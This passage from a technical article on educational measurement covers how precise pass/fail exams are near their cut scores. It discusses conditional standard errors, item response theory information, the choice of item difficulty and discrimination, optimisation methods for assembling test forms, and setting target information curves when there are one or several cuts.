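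The gap does not mean that using item response theory yielded more evidence from the answers. The cuts were around 57% correct, close to where raw-score error is largest, while 69% of examinees passed the average item. The test characteristic curve was therefore probably steeper at the cut than at the abilities of typical examinees. A steep curve makes the ability error at the cut small compared with the spread of abilities in the group. The binomial formula also includes error from choosing items at random, although the schools built their exams to a plan. It also overstates the variance of items that allow half points, which were part of every exam.

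However, 0.88 is probably somewhat generous. The model left out guessing, which reduces the information an item provides, although many items had five answer options. On average, about 13% of an exam's items failed one of the fit checks. Most of these were easy items with low discrimination, and the model overstates their information because it gives every item the same discrimination.

Conditional reliability also depends on who takes the exam, because its formula includes S². At the pass mark of the invented 100-item exam, conditional reliability is 0.90 for the group with many strong examinees and 0.51 for the more uniform group, although the standard error there is the same for both.

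The Swiss exams show the same effect. Weak students tend to drop out during medical school, so later cohorts are more alike. From the first year to the fifth, mean conditional reliability at the cut fell from 0.81 to 0.56 with the binomial formula and from 0.90 to 0.83 with item response theory, even though the later exams tended to be longer, which normally increases precision. The binomial error depends only on the score and the number of items, so the fall in binomial reliability mostly reflects the smaller variance among the students.

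Lahner and colleagues considered it "a dubious practice" to choose a theory because it gives higher figures. They preferred item response theory for these exams because it places items and examinees on one scale, which suits a pass mark that represents minimum competence. That is a good reason to prefer the ability scale, but the standard error is an easier way to judge whether a particular exam is precise enough at its cut.

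### What the professional standards require near a cut

The main guidance on reporting precision in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest edition listed in NCME's *Testing Standards* is from 2014. A revision is under way. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people responsible for it, and AERA and NCME invited comments on proposed changes at a 2026 meeting.

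Under Standard 2.14 of the 2014 edition, test makers should report conditional standard errors at several score levels when possible and appropriate, unless there is evidence that the error is constant. If the test has cut scores for selection or classification, they should report the standard errors near each cut. The 1999 edition had nearly the same rule. Under Standard 2.13, errors should be in the units of each reported score, so a test that reports both raw scores and ability estimates needs standard errors for both. According to the chapter's commentary, the pattern of error along the scale can change when the units do.

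Under Standard 2.16, test makers should estimate the percentage of examinees whom the test would classify the same way on two occasions. Statisticians can estimate this from one sitting by fitting a model to the distribution of scores. Nelson did this for a 70-item certification test that 58% of 603 candidates passed. Three methods gave estimates of 80% to 82%, so about one candidate in five would get a different result on a second sitting.

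This percentage can also make a test look better than it is. In Nelson's data, 11,190 applicants to an engineering school took a 25-item physics exam, and 3% passed. The estimated consistency was 96%. But two sets of randomly assigned results with the same pass rate would agree about 94% of the time, because nearly everyone fails in both. Kappa, an index that removes the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model. The conditional standard error at the pass mark does not have this problem, because adding thousands of applicants who are certain to fail does not change it.

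## Placing items at the cut and what it gains

A test maker can shrink the standard error at the cut by adding items, but writing and trying out new items is expensive. It is often cheaper to choose items whose difficulty is close to the cut. Forty such items can give as precise a decision as 80 items spread over a wide range of difficulty.

### The rule

Birnbaum set up the design problem with two abilities, a lower one that the test makers consider definitely too low and a higher one they consider definitely sufficient. Only wrong decisions about examinees outside that interval count as errors. Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà summarise his solution in *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*. Wrong decisions are generally rarest when the items have the highest discrimination available and difficulties inside the interval. If the two abilities converge on a single cut, all the items should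 have the same difficulty, which also gives the most information at the cut.

*Some Latent Trait Models* treats the whole exam as one big item that an examinee either passes or fails, which helps show why information at the cut matters. The chance of passing rises with ability along a curve. The exam's difficulty is the ability at which an examinee passes half the time, and its discrimination is the curve's slope at that point. Birnbaum showed that on a long test this slope is proportional to √I, where I is the test information. If scores follow a normal distribution, the slope at the cut is √(I/2π), or about 0.4√I. Magnano and colleagues compared this approximation with exact calculations and found that it held in every case they computed.

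The invented 100-item exam has 24 units of information at its cut, so an examinee's chance of passing rises there by about 2 percentage points for each hundredth of a logit. The exam's curve is about eight times as steep as that of any single item. More information at the cut makes the curve steeper, which leaves fewer examinees with an uncertain result.

The rule is therefore to choose the items with the most information at the cut. Lord's 1980 book uses the same criterion in its chapter on mastery tests, which decide whether an examinee has learned enough.

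The rule is to choose items by their information at the cut, not just by their difficulty. In the earlier three-item example, the steeper item C gives three times as much information at the cut as item A, though only A's difficulty is exactly at the cut. An item at the cut with a = 0.5 would give only 0.06 units, less than item B, whose difficulty is two logits away. When examinees can guess, the best items are slightly easier than the cut, because guessing moves an item's point of maximum information above its difficulty.

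### Why ranking the items is enough when only length is limited

If test length is the only restriction, a test maker can find the 50 items in a bank of 500 that together give the most information at the cut by calculating each item's information there and taking the top 50. This works because, under local independence, the test information is a sum, and an item adds the same amount to it whichever other items are in the test. The test maker therefore doesn't have to compare all of the roughly 10⁶⁹ possible tests of 50 items, which no computer could do.

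No other set of 50 items can give more information at the cut, because any other set has a lower-ranked item in place of one of the top 50, and replacing it with the omitted item would raise the total or leave it unchanged. Theunissen, in *Some Applications of Optimization Algorithms in Test Design and Adaptive Testing*, derives the same result from a 1957 theorem by George Dantzig about the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. Here each item takes up one place in the bag, and its value is its information at the cut.

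### How much the placement gains

Suppose a test has n items with the same discrimination a, and nobody guesses. If every difficulty equals the cut, each item gives its maximum information there, a²/4. The test is then a peaked test, meaning that its items cluster at one difficulty, and its information at the cut is

na²/4.

Now suppose the test maker spreads the same items evenly over a range of W logits centred on the cut. There are n/W items per logit, and each gives less information the further its difficulty is from the cut. Adding up their contributions amounts to multiplying n/W by the area under one item's information curve. That area is a, so the information at the cut is about

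na/W.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the gain from moving every item to the cut, which is aW/4.

The formula for the spread test assumes that the range is wide enough to contain nearly all the area under the curve. For a test taker at the cut, the exact share is the chance of passing an item W/2 logits too easy minus the chance of passing one W/2 logits too hard. With a = 1 and W = 8, these chances are 98.2% and 1.8%, so the range holds 96.4% of the area. For 40 items, na/W is 5 and the corrected information is 4.8, compared with 10 for the peaked test. With W = 2, the range holds only 46% of the area, and the peaked test gains just 8% over the spread one. A test whose items are all within a logit of the cut therefore already has most of the benefit of peaking.

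The table compares five tests of 40 items. It also includes a test whose items are all 3 logits too easy, so an examinee at the cut answers each one correctly 95% of the time. The last two columns assume normally distributed errors. The final column shows the distance from the cut, 1.28 standard errors, beyond which an examinee's chance of a wrong decision falls below 10%.

| Test of 40 items | Information at the cut | Standard error (logits) | Wrong fails, half a logit above the cut | Distance for under 10% wrong (logits) |
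|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, all at the cut | 10 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.41 |
| a = 1, spread over 8 logits | 4.8 | 0.46 | 14% | 0.58 |
| a = 1, all 3 logits too easy | 1.8 | 0.74 | 25% | 0.95 |
| a = 2, all at the cut | 40 | 0.16 | under 0.1% | 0.20 |
| a = 2, spread over 8 logits | 10 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.41 |

With a = 1, the spread test would need 83 items to give as much information at the cut as 40 items placed there, and the too-easy test would need 221. Half of the spread test's 40 items are more than two logits from the cut, and they supply only 21% of its information there.

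Placement matters more when items are steeper. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information of the peaked test but only doubles that of the spread test, so the gain from placement rises from about twofold to fourfold. A large error in difficulty also loses more information. Forty items with a = 2 that were all 3 logits too easy would give only 0.4 units at the cut.

An examinee exactly at the cut still fails about half the time on all five tests, so the share of wrong decisions in a group depends on how many examinees are near the cut. If abilities are normally distributed around the cut with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the peaked test with a = 1 misclassifies about 10% of the group, the spread test 14% and the too-easy test 20%. Doubling the information at the cut removes fewer than a third of the wrong decisions, because many of the remaining errors involve examinees very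 close to the cut.

Peaking makes the score less useful for other purposes. For an examinee 3 logits above the cut, the peaked test with a = 1 gives 1.8 units of information and the spread test gives 3.7, so the spread test is better for ranking strong examinees. It is still not better for deciding whether they pass, because that decision depends on information at the cut rather than at the examinee's own ability. This examinee's expected score is 13 standard errors above the pass mark of 20 on the peaked test and 7 on the spread test.

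### Two school tests moved off target

The too-easy test is an extreme case. Lam (2012), in *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Item Parameters on IRT Information*, studied milder mismatches in two real tests from American state assessments. The mathematics test had 39 items worth 54 points, and the English test had 42 items worth 68 points. Both mixed multiple-choice questions with questions that required longer written answers, and each had three cuts that sorted students into four performance levels.

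Lam simulated the answers of 10,000 students whose abilities had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She then made every item easier by one standard deviation of ability, harder by one, or harder by two, and simulated the answers again. To measure errors near a cut, she counted how often students one standard error below it ended up above it (false passes). She also counted how often students one standard error above it ended up below it (false fails). The table shows her results for mathematics, with false passes first and false fails second. The last column is the share of all students placed in the correct level out of the four.

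| Change in difficulty | Cut at −0.51 | Cut at 0.23 | Cut at 1.11 | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% / 15.0% | 15.2% / 16.9% | 13.2% / 19.1% | 70.8% |
| 1 easier | 15.7% / 18.1% | 20.6% / 25.2% | 23.9% / 30.5% | 59.8% |
| 1 harder | 26.6% / 22.7% | 20.1% / 16.3% | 9.5% / 10.8% | 69.1% |
| 2 harder | 32.7% / 29.9% | 28.5% / 25.2% | 16.2% / 10.9% | 60.3% |

The normal approximation predicts that a student one standard error from a cut gets the wrong result 16% of the time, and the original test's two error rates average 16% at every cut. The theory also predicts the altered tests' error rates well if Lam kept the distances fixed at the original test's standard errors. Making every item one unit harder moves the whole information curve up by one unit. Information at the highest cut therefore rises from about 12 to about 19.5, the value the original test had one unit lower,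 at 0.11. For a student 0.29 units from that cut, which was one standard error on the original test, the predicted error rate is 10%. Lam found error rates of 9.5% and 10.8%.

At the lowest cut, the same harder test has less than half the information of the original. Whether a change in difficulty improves a test therefore depends on which decision matters most. A state that cared mainly about identifying its top students would prefer the harder version, although it places slightly fewer students correctly overall.

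On the original test, false passes outnumber false fails at the lowest cut (−0.51), and false fails outnumber false passes at the highest (1.11). The choice of items does not explain this pattern, which probably comes from Lam's scoring method. The method combines a student's answers with an assumed distribution of abilities, which pulls every estimate towards the average of 0. This raises estimates near the lowest cut and lowers them near the highest.

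The pull may also explain why consistency fell much less than accuracy on the mathematics test with easier items. Lam found that consistency, the share of students who would get the same level on two parallel versions, fell only from 68.1% to 65.6%, while the share in the correct level fell by 11 points, so consistency alone would have missed most of the loss. If the scoring pushes a student into the wrong level in the same direction each time, both versions will give the same wrong level.

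Results for the English test were similar. The original version placed 76.3% of students correctly, compared with 69.2% for the easier version, 72.8% for the harder one and 62.8% for the hardest. At the lowest cut, the hardest version raised the rate of false passes from 17.4% to 36.0%.

Improving a test that is already near its target gains much less. For mathematics, Lam built an "optimal" test by moving some items closer to the cuts and raising the discrimination of others. Information rose from 19.5 to 23 at the middle cut and from 12 to 16.5 at the highest, but the share of students placed in the correct level rose by only about two percentage points, to 72.9%. All of these results come from answers that Lam simulated with the same kind of model she used to score them. Real answers would not fit the model so well, so the results check the theory's arithmetic but are little evidence of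 how well it describes students.

### When more information does not reduce errors

A count of correct answers is a whole number, and on a short or badly placed test this can matter as much as the information. On the too-easy test with a = 1, an examinee at the cut has an expected score of 38.1 out of 40, and one more point corresponds to about 0.55 logits. The test maker must set the pass mark at 38 or 39. With a mark of 38, an examinee half a logit above the cut fails 11% of the time, and an examinee half a logit below it passes 41% of the time. With a mark of 39, these rates are 33% and 18%. Each pair averages about 26%, close to the 25% in the table, so the choice of mark mostly affects how the errors divide between the two examinees.

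Magnano and colleagues found a subtler example in a test of ten items with a = 1, difficulties from −0.89 to 0.81, and a cut at an ability of −0.20. Judged by its standard error at the cut, the test was nearly ideal: 0.65 logits, against a minimum of 0.63 for ten such items. A score of 5 corresponds to an estimated ability of −0.23, just below the cut, so the pass mark had to be 6. But an examinee needs an ability of about −0.02 to have an even chance of scoring 6 or more. Examinees between −0.20 and −0.02 should therefore pass but are more likely to fail. In a simulation, those at −0.17 failed 59% of the time.

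Replacing the easiest and the hardest item with two items exactly at the cut, as the placement rule recommends, raised information at the cut from 2.36 to 2.44. Examinees at −0.17, who should pass, failed slightly less often (58% of the time), but examinees at −0.39, who should fail, passed 31% of the time instead of 28%. The new items were a little easier on average than the ones they replaced, so everyone was more likely to reach six correct answers. In a group with many examinees just below the cut, the new test could produce more wrong decisions despite its higher information at the cut.

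The remedy is to check both the information at the cut and the ability at which an examinee passes half the time, which should be as close to the cut as possible. That ability equals the cut exactly when the test has an odd number of equally discriminating items, all placed at the cut, but not when the number is even. On the peaked test of 40 items with a pass mark of 20, for example, an examinee at the cut passes 56% of the time. Magnano and colleagues recommend making the items slightly harder in such cases.

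The problem shrinks as a test gets longer. When a = 1, neighbouring raw scores correspond to abilities at least 4/n logits apart, which is 0.4 logits for ten items and 0.1 for 40. Weighting each item by its discrimination also helps, because it allows many more possible scores. But in one ten-item example from the same paper, errors of 0.1 in the estimated discriminations made an examinee's position on the ability scale uncertain by about 0.09 logits, comparable to the gap that weighting was meant to close.

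### Assembling a form from a bank of items

Test makers usually start from a target information curve, which shows how much information the test should have at each ability. Lam describes a procedure that Lord published in 1977. The test maker draws the target, picks items whose information fills the hardest parts of the curve to fill, adds up the information from the items chosen so far, and continues until the total is close to the target. For a test with one cut, the target has a single peak. If the cut is uncertain or there are several cuts, the target has to be wider.

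The information a test needs at the cut depends on which errors the test maker will accept. Suppose an examinee half a logit from the cut should get the wrong result no more than 5% of the time. Half a logit must then equal at least 1.645 standard errors, so the information at the cut must be at least (1.645/0.5)², or 10.8. With a = 1, this takes 44 items, all at the cut. Lam notes that test makers sometimes aim for an information of 10, because it corresponds to a reliability of 0.90 in a group whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1. This target is convenient, but it isn't based on which errors near the cut are tolerable.

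Real tests have restrictions besides length. A nursing exam made up of only the 50 most informative items might contain nothing about medication. If the only other rule is a fixed number of items from each topic, and each item belongs to one topic, the test maker can still use ranking, but must rank each topic's items separately.

Ranking items by information can fail when they use different amounts of a limited resource, such as testing time. Suppose a test lasts 60 minutes, and the bank contains one 40-minute item with 0.9 units of information at the cut and two 30-minute items with 0.5 units each. The long item ranks first, both in total information and in information per minute, but choosing it leaves no time for either of the shorter items, which together would give 1.0 units.

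For such cases the test maker can state the whole problem as a binary program. Each item i in the bank gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the item is in the test and 0 if it is not. If Iᵢ is the item's information at the cut, a simple version is:

maximise the sum of Iᵢxᵢ,

subject to

- sum of all xᵢ = 50 (the length),
- sum of xᵢ over the medication items ≥ 6 (content),
- x₃ + x₇ ≤ 1 (items 3 and 7 are too alike to appear together),
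- sum of xᵢ over last year's items ≤ 10 (reuse).

The rule about similar items also protects local independence. Each added restriction either lowers the information at the cut or leaves it unchanged, because it removes some of the possible tests. The test maker can see how much a restriction reduces precision by solving the problem with and without it.

Theunissen also reverses the problem, so that the program looks for the shortest test whose information reaches a target at every chosen ability, instead of maximising information for a given length. At each of these abilities, the items' informations must sum to at least the target. This suits a test maker who has settled on an acceptable standard error and wants to use as few items as possible.

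A computer usually starts by relaxing the problem so that each xᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it a linear program and much easier to solve. In the 60-minute example, the relaxed solution takes the long item and two-thirds of a short one, for a total of 1.23. No real test can exceed that total. The computer then picks a fractional item, solves the problem once with that item included and once with it excluded, and keeps dividing the problem this way until it has a whole-number solution that no remaining branch can improve on.

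In the worst case, the time needed to find an exact solution can grow exponentially with the size of the bank. But Theunissen reports exact solutions in 41 to 130 seconds on a DEC-10 mainframe in the 1980s, for problems with 300 or 500 items and targets at up to five ability levels.

A shortcut by his colleague Verstralen was even faster. It finds the ability level where the test's information is furthest below the target, adds the unused item with the most information there, subtracts that item's information from what is still needed at every level, and repeats until the target is met at all of them. On a personal computer it took 6 to 14 seconds and found the shortest possible test in all five reported problems, though there was no proof that it always would.

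Reuse is harder to handle when an exam needs several forms with no items in common, for example to stop early candidates from passing questions on to later ones. Ranking the bank separately for each form would choose the same items every time. Theunissen treats this as a matching problem, where each item can fill at most one place in one form. The value of a match is the item's information at the ability that form is meant for. Because of the problem's structure, ordinary linear programming gives whole-number answers without further search.

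He had in mind forms of increasing difficulty, such as tests that follow a pupil's progress. In a licensing exam, where all the forms share one cut, maximising the total does not ensure that the forms are equally precise. An item adds the same amount to the total whichever form it is in, so putting all the best items into one form gives the same total as dividing them fairly. Chance would then have more effect on the results of candidates who get a weaker form. To prevent this, the test maker has to require every form to reach the same target at the cut.

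### Targeting two certification exams

Measurement Research Associates' *Targeting Multiple Choice Examinations for Accurate Outcomes* (2008) describes how the firm replaced very easy and very hard items in two professional certification exams with items nearer the pass point. It counted an item as targeted if between 30% and 80% of candidates answered it correctly.

| | Targeted items | Average item difficulty | Passing standard | Correct answers needed to pass |
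|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam 1, first year | 26% | 5.00 | 5.63 | 61% |
| Exam 1, second year | 47% | 5.74 | 5.63 | 48% |
| Exam 2, first year | 49% | 5.00 | 5.73 | 65% |
| Exam 2, second year | 74% | 5.76 | 5.73 | 49% |

The standard stayed the same on the ability scale, so candidates needed a lower percentage of correct answers to pass the harder exams. According to the firm, the drawbacks are that item writers often find it difficult to write items at the required level and that a targeted exam looks harder to candidates.

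The paper does not report standard errors from before and after the change, so we can only estimate the gain roughly. The percentages in the last column fit the difficulties well if one unit of the firm's scale is about one logit. On that scale, the average item was about 0.6 to 0.7 logits too easy for someone at the cut in the first year, and within about 0.1 logits in the second. If all items in an exam had the same difficulty and discrimination, this change would raise the information at the cut by about 10% for the first exam and 14% for the second, the same as adding about five to seven items to a 50-item test. The actual gain was probably larger, because the firm also removed items far from the cut.

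The 30% to 80% rule also only approximates closeness to the cut, because an item's pass rate depends on who takes the exam. If the typical candidate is two logits above the cut, an item with a = 1 placed exactly at the cut has a pass rate above 80%, and the rule would discard it in favour of harder items that measure strong candidates more precisely. A test maker who has estimated the item difficulties can avoid this by ranking items by their information at the cut.

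## How widely to spread items when the cut is uncertain

Placing every item at the cut works well if the test maker knows where the cut is relative to the items, but that knowledge is often rough. A licensing board may raise its standard after the items are written, or the trial group may have been too small to give good estimates of difficulty. If a standard is stated only in words, someone has to judge its position on the ability scale. In each case the items can end up some distance d from the true cut. Because an item's information depends only on θ − b, the effect is the same whether the cut or the item difficulties are off by d.

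### The best discrimination for a misplaced cut

An item with discrimination a, d logits from the cut, gives x²P(1 − P)/d² units of information there, where x = ad and P = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). For a given d, the best discrimination maximizes x²P(1 − P). Setting the derivative to zero gives x(2P − 1) = 2, so x ≈ 2.4. This gives the earlier rule that the best discrimination is about 2.4/d. An item with that discrimination gives 0.44/d² units.

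| Distance from item to cut (logits) | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 | Best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.68 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

If the cut is misjudged by one logit, the item with a = 4 loses about 93% of its information, while the item with a = 1 loses only 21%. The steepest item provides the most information when the error is half a logit and the least when it is two logits.

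A pilot study can keep d small. The makers of the state exam in Dutch as a second language try out new items on language students and predict how hard each new exam will be (Verstralen, Bechger and Maris, 2001, *The Combined Use of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*). For nine listening exams, the predicted and actual average pass rates both stayed between 63% and 68%. A difference of five percentage points in that range is about 0.2 logits if a = 1, and at that distance even an item with a = 4 keeps 86% of its information. A test maker without a pilot or a long series of past exams could easily be off by a logit or more.

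Averaging an item's information over all the places the cut might be can hide how little the item gives when it is far from the cut. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the averages are 0.21 for a = 1, 0.61 for a = 2 and 1.46 for a = 4. The item with a = 4 has the highest average, but most of it comes from cases where the cut is very close to the item. In about 41% of cases the item with a = 2 gives more information. For example, if the cut is 1.5 logits away, forty items with a = 4 give 1.6 units, for a standard error of 0.8 logits, while forty with a = 2 give 7.2 units and a standard error of 0.37. A test maker who must avoid a useless test should look at the information in the bad cases as well as the average.

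### The attenuation paradox

Test theorists met the same problem in the 1940s when they wanted scores to rank a whole group well. They studied the correlation between score and ability, which they called validity. Raising a test's reliability normally raises this correlation, but raising it beyond some point lowers the correlation. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the paradox to Harold Gulliksen, who pointed out in 1945 that the variance of test scores is greatest when half the group gets zero and the other half a perfect score. Classical theory gave no reason to reject this result, though no one would want it. Gulliksen still advised choosing highly correlated items that about half the group would pass. In 1946 Ledyard Tucker described the extreme case, in which all the items are equally difficult and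 perfectly reliable. An examinee who passes one item then passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and perfect.

The table shows the effect in a hypothetical 40-item test in which every item's difficulty equals the group's average ability. Abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the score is the number of correct answers.

| Discrimination of every item | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
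|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Steep items distinguish well between people near one ability level and poorly between people elsewhere. The correlation falls because it is calculated over everyone in the group, including people far from that level. For the same reason, a steep item performs badly when the cut is far from the item's difficulty.

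In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) replied to Loevinger that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox arises in real aptitude and achievement tests. He also argued that it is unsurprising for a single validity coefficient to behave oddly, since it averages over very different examinees, and that the basic concept is a test's power to discriminate for a specified decision about a specified examinee. On that view, there is no paradox when the cut is known, because more discrimination there is always better. Problems arise when the decision turns out to differ from the one specified.

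Makers of conventional tests also still follow the old advice. Weiss (2011) explains in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* that they often maximise reliability by choosing highly discriminating items of average difficulty. The resulting test gives the most information near the average examinee's level, which is well above the pass mark if most candidates are.

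### A peaked test and two spread ones

Spreading the items protects against a misplaced cut. The price is precision at the place where the test maker expected the cut to be.

The next table compares three tests of 40 items with a = 2. One has all its items at the expected cut, another spreads them evenly over one logit on either side, and the third spreads them evenly over two. Each percentage is the chance of a wrong decision for an examinee half a logit from the true cut, assuming normally distributed errors.

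| True cut's distance from the expected one | All at the expected cut | Spread 1 logit either side | Spread 2 logits either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 (under 0.1%) | 30.5 (0.3%) | 19.3 (1.4%) |
| 1 | 16.8 (2.0%) | 19.3 (1.4%) | 17.6 (1.8%) |
| 2 | 2.8 (20%) | 4.7 (14%) | 10.0 (6%) |

The peaked test has about twice the information of the widest one when the cut is where the test maker expected it. The two have equal information when the cut is just under one logit from that point, and at two logits the widest test has three and a half times as much as the peaked one. Using the peaked test instead of the widest one raises decision accuracy by just over one percentage point if the cut is where expected, and lowers it by 14 points if the cut is two logits off. The 20% for the peaked test is approximate because scores there are bunched near the maximum, as on the too-easy test described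 earlier.

If the cut could be off by up to one logit, spreading the items over one logit on either side seems a good compromise. That test has more information than the peaked test at the edge of the range and a quarter less at the centre. If the cut could be off by two logits, the widest of the three tests is clearly safest. If it could be off by only half a logit, the peaked test still has 31 units of information at the edge, so there is no reason to spread the items.

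The spread of the items makes little difference when they are flatter. Forty items with a = 1 placed at the expected cut give 10.0, 7.9 and 4.2 units of information at 0, 1 and 2 logits from it. The same items give 7.6, 6.8 and 4.8 units if they are spread over two logits on either side. A flat item already has a wide information curve, so spreading such items loses some precision in the middle and gains almost nothing at the edges.

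Errors in the difficulties of individual items have a milder effect than an error in the cut. Suppose a test maker aims 40 items with a = 2 at the cut, but each item's difficulty misses it by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The test will have about 24 units of information at the cut. This total will vary little, because the errors spread the items around the cut and the large and small misses average out. If one shared error instead moves all the items together, as an error in the cut would, the average is still 24 units, but a single test could have nearly 40 or fewer than 3.

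### Several cuts on one scale

Many tests, such as the American state assessments that Lam studied, sort people into more than two classes and so have several cuts. Test makers used to set an information target at an ability typical of each class. Verstralen and Verhelst (1991), in *The Sample Strategy Of A Test Information Function In Computerized Test Design*, argue that the targets should be set at the boundaries between classes, because a small error there can change a person's class.

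They illustrate the problem with a test that needs at least 30 units of information at each of two cuts, −1 and +1, using as few items as possible. Items of difficulty −1, 0 and +1 are available in unlimited numbers. If every item has a = 1, the shortest test has 153 items, all at 0. With a = 2 it has 57, about half at each cut. With a = 4 it has 16, and with a = 8 it has 4.

The shape of the best information curve depends on how far apart the cuts are compared with the width of an item's curve. For two equally important cuts, items halfway between them are best if the cuts are less than about 2.6/a logits apart (2.6 logits for a = 1, 1.3 for a = 2). Beyond that distance, the best positions separate and move towards the cuts, and the curve develops two peaks.

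For the four-item test with a = 8, the formula 1/√I greatly overstates the error at θ = 0. The test has 0.086 units of information there, which corresponds to a standard error of 3.4 logits. But in 99.9% of cases, an examinee at 0 passes both items at −1, fails both at +1, and gets an estimate of exactly 0. The formula fails because it treats the information as constant near the examinee, when it peaks sharply one logit away on either side.

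Verstralen and Verhelst derived a better approximation. For the weighted score Σa·u, the slope and the variance both equal the test information, so the expected scores of two people differ by the area M under the information curve between their abilities. The chance that someone at ability θ gets an estimate on the wrong side of a cut is therefore about

Φ(−M / √I(θ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and M is the area between θ and the cut. A tall peak at the cut adds to this area for everyone, however little information the test has at their own ability.

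One check used exact calculations to compare a 20-item test, with ten items at each of two very distant cuts, to a 60-item test that had about the same information at the cuts and kept that level everywhere between them. Both tests misclassified an examinee 0.7 logits above the lower cut about 21% of the time. At 1.8 logits above it, the longer test was slightly better, with 0.6% errors against 0.9%. The 40 extra items contributed almost nothing to the classification.

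In less extreme cases, a plateau, meaning a curve that stays roughly level over a range, is a serious alternative to two peaks. Suppose a test has 40 items with a = 2 and cuts at −1 and +1. Putting half the items at each cut gives 21.4 units of information at both cuts and 16.8 in the middle. Spreading them evenly from −1 to +1 gives 19.3 at both cuts and 30.5 in the middle. The plateau gives up about a tenth of the information at the cuts but protects against either cut moving inwards.

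Either way, the test gives about half as much information at each cut as a single-purpose test would, so the standard error is around 40% larger. Separate tests make sense when the test maker knows in advance which decision each examinee needs, as with a basic and an advanced certificate. Each person then takes 40 items and gets the full 40 units of information at the relevant cut. If everyone needs both decisions, using separate tests amounts to giving everyone a longer test.

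### A target curve from the cost of errors

All these comparisons start from a given set of items. Kato, in *Setting a Target Test Information Function for Assembly of IRT-Based Classification Tests*, starts instead from the share of wrong decisions that the test maker will accept and works out the information curve required to meet it. He puts the cut at 0 and assumes normally distributed abilities with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1. He assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong decision, whether a false pass or a false fail, and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the share of examinees whom the test misclassifies.

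If T(θ) is the test's information at θ, an examinee at θ gets the wrong result with probability Φ(−|θ|√T(θ)). Averaging over the group gives the overall error rate. Many different curves would produce the same rate, so Kato chooses a smooth one with a single peak,

T(θ) = 22.6 / (θ² + s²),

and lets a computer find the s that gives the desired rate. The curve is highest at the cut and falls to half that height s logits away.

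| Acceptable share of wrong decisions | Information at the cut, group centred on the cut | Information at the cut, group centred 1 logit below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 (s = 1.48) | 4.0 (s = 2.37) |
| 15% | 4.2 (s = 2.33) | 1.7 (s = 3.66) |
| 20% | 2.0 (s = 3.35) | 0.8 (s = 5.16) |

The strictest target in the table is easy to meet. Forty-two items with a = 1, all at the cut, meet or exceed it out to almost 3 logits on either side. The targets in the right-hand column are lower because fewer examinees are near the cut, but they apply only to that group of examinees. A stronger group taking the same test would produce more errors.

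Kato presents the curve as a starting point for people who have no other guidance. The constant 22.6 comes from his choice of a one-in-a-million error rate for examinees infinitely far from the cut, and he warns that s is sensitive to it. He also leaves open how to handle several cuts, or false passes and false fails that are not equally serious. When one error is more serious than the other, the main change needed is usually to the pass mark. If a false pass is nine times as serious as a false fail, and nothing else is known about the examinee, the test maker should pass only examinees whose chance of being above the cut is at least 90%. Their estimates must be at least 1.28 standard errors above the cut, or 0.41 logits when the information is 10. The item difficulties should then move up by about the same amount, which changes very little when a = 1.

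An earlier version of Kato's method produced two-peaked curves for a single cut, which he found "not very useful". The two peaks probably arose because his error formula uses only the information at the examinee's own ability. Someone exactly at the cut has an even chance of passing on any test, so in that formula information at the cut doesn't reduce anyone's error, and it seems best placed on either side.

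The same shortcut may explain a finding that appears to contradict the placement rule. In *Classification Accuracy and Consistency Under Different Maximum Information Locations*, Huang, Chen and Zhang simulated tests with guessing and compared two ways of estimating how many examinees a test classifies correctly. Lawrence Rudner's method relies on the standard error at each examinee's own ability. Under that method, short tests of 20 or 50 items did better with their peak near the group's average than at the cut, provided the average was far from the cut. The position of the peak made less difference under Won-Chan Lee's method, which works from the distribution of the scores.

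Suppose a test has 20 items with a = 1, the cut is at 0 and an examinee's ability is 1. Whether the items are all at 0 or all at 2, they are one logit from the examinee, so information at the examinee's ability is 3.9. A formula based on that information therefore predicts the same error rate, 2.4%, for both tests. The formula of Verstralen and Verhelst gives about 1% for items at the cut and 7% for items at 2. An exact calculation for the test with items at 2, using a pass mark of 3, gives 6.5%. The example supports the placement rule, though guessing makes the real simulations more complicated.

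### What breadth costs when the cut is known

Even a test maker who is sure of the cut may want a broad test, for instance to track examinees who are still approaching it. A test with 40 items at the cut, each with a = 2, measures these examinees poorly. Someone two logits below the cut has a 1.8% chance of passing each item and a 48% chance of scoring zero, so the test would usually miss an improvement from three logits below to two.

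Items need to be spread only on the side of the cut where the examinees are. Spreading the 40 items evenly from two logits below the cut up to the cut gives 19.3 units of information at both ends of that range. This is the same information at the cut as a spread of two logits in both directions, and nearly twice as much two logits below it. Compared with placing every item at the cut, either spread reduces the information there by about half and raises the standard error from 0.16 to 0.23 logits.

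A separate progress test avoids that problem, and it can be easier for weaker examinees and harder for stronger ones. When the stakes at the cut are high, I expect most test makers would find the extra items worth it. Schools that measure growth often use adaptive tests, which choose each item to suit the student's estimated level.

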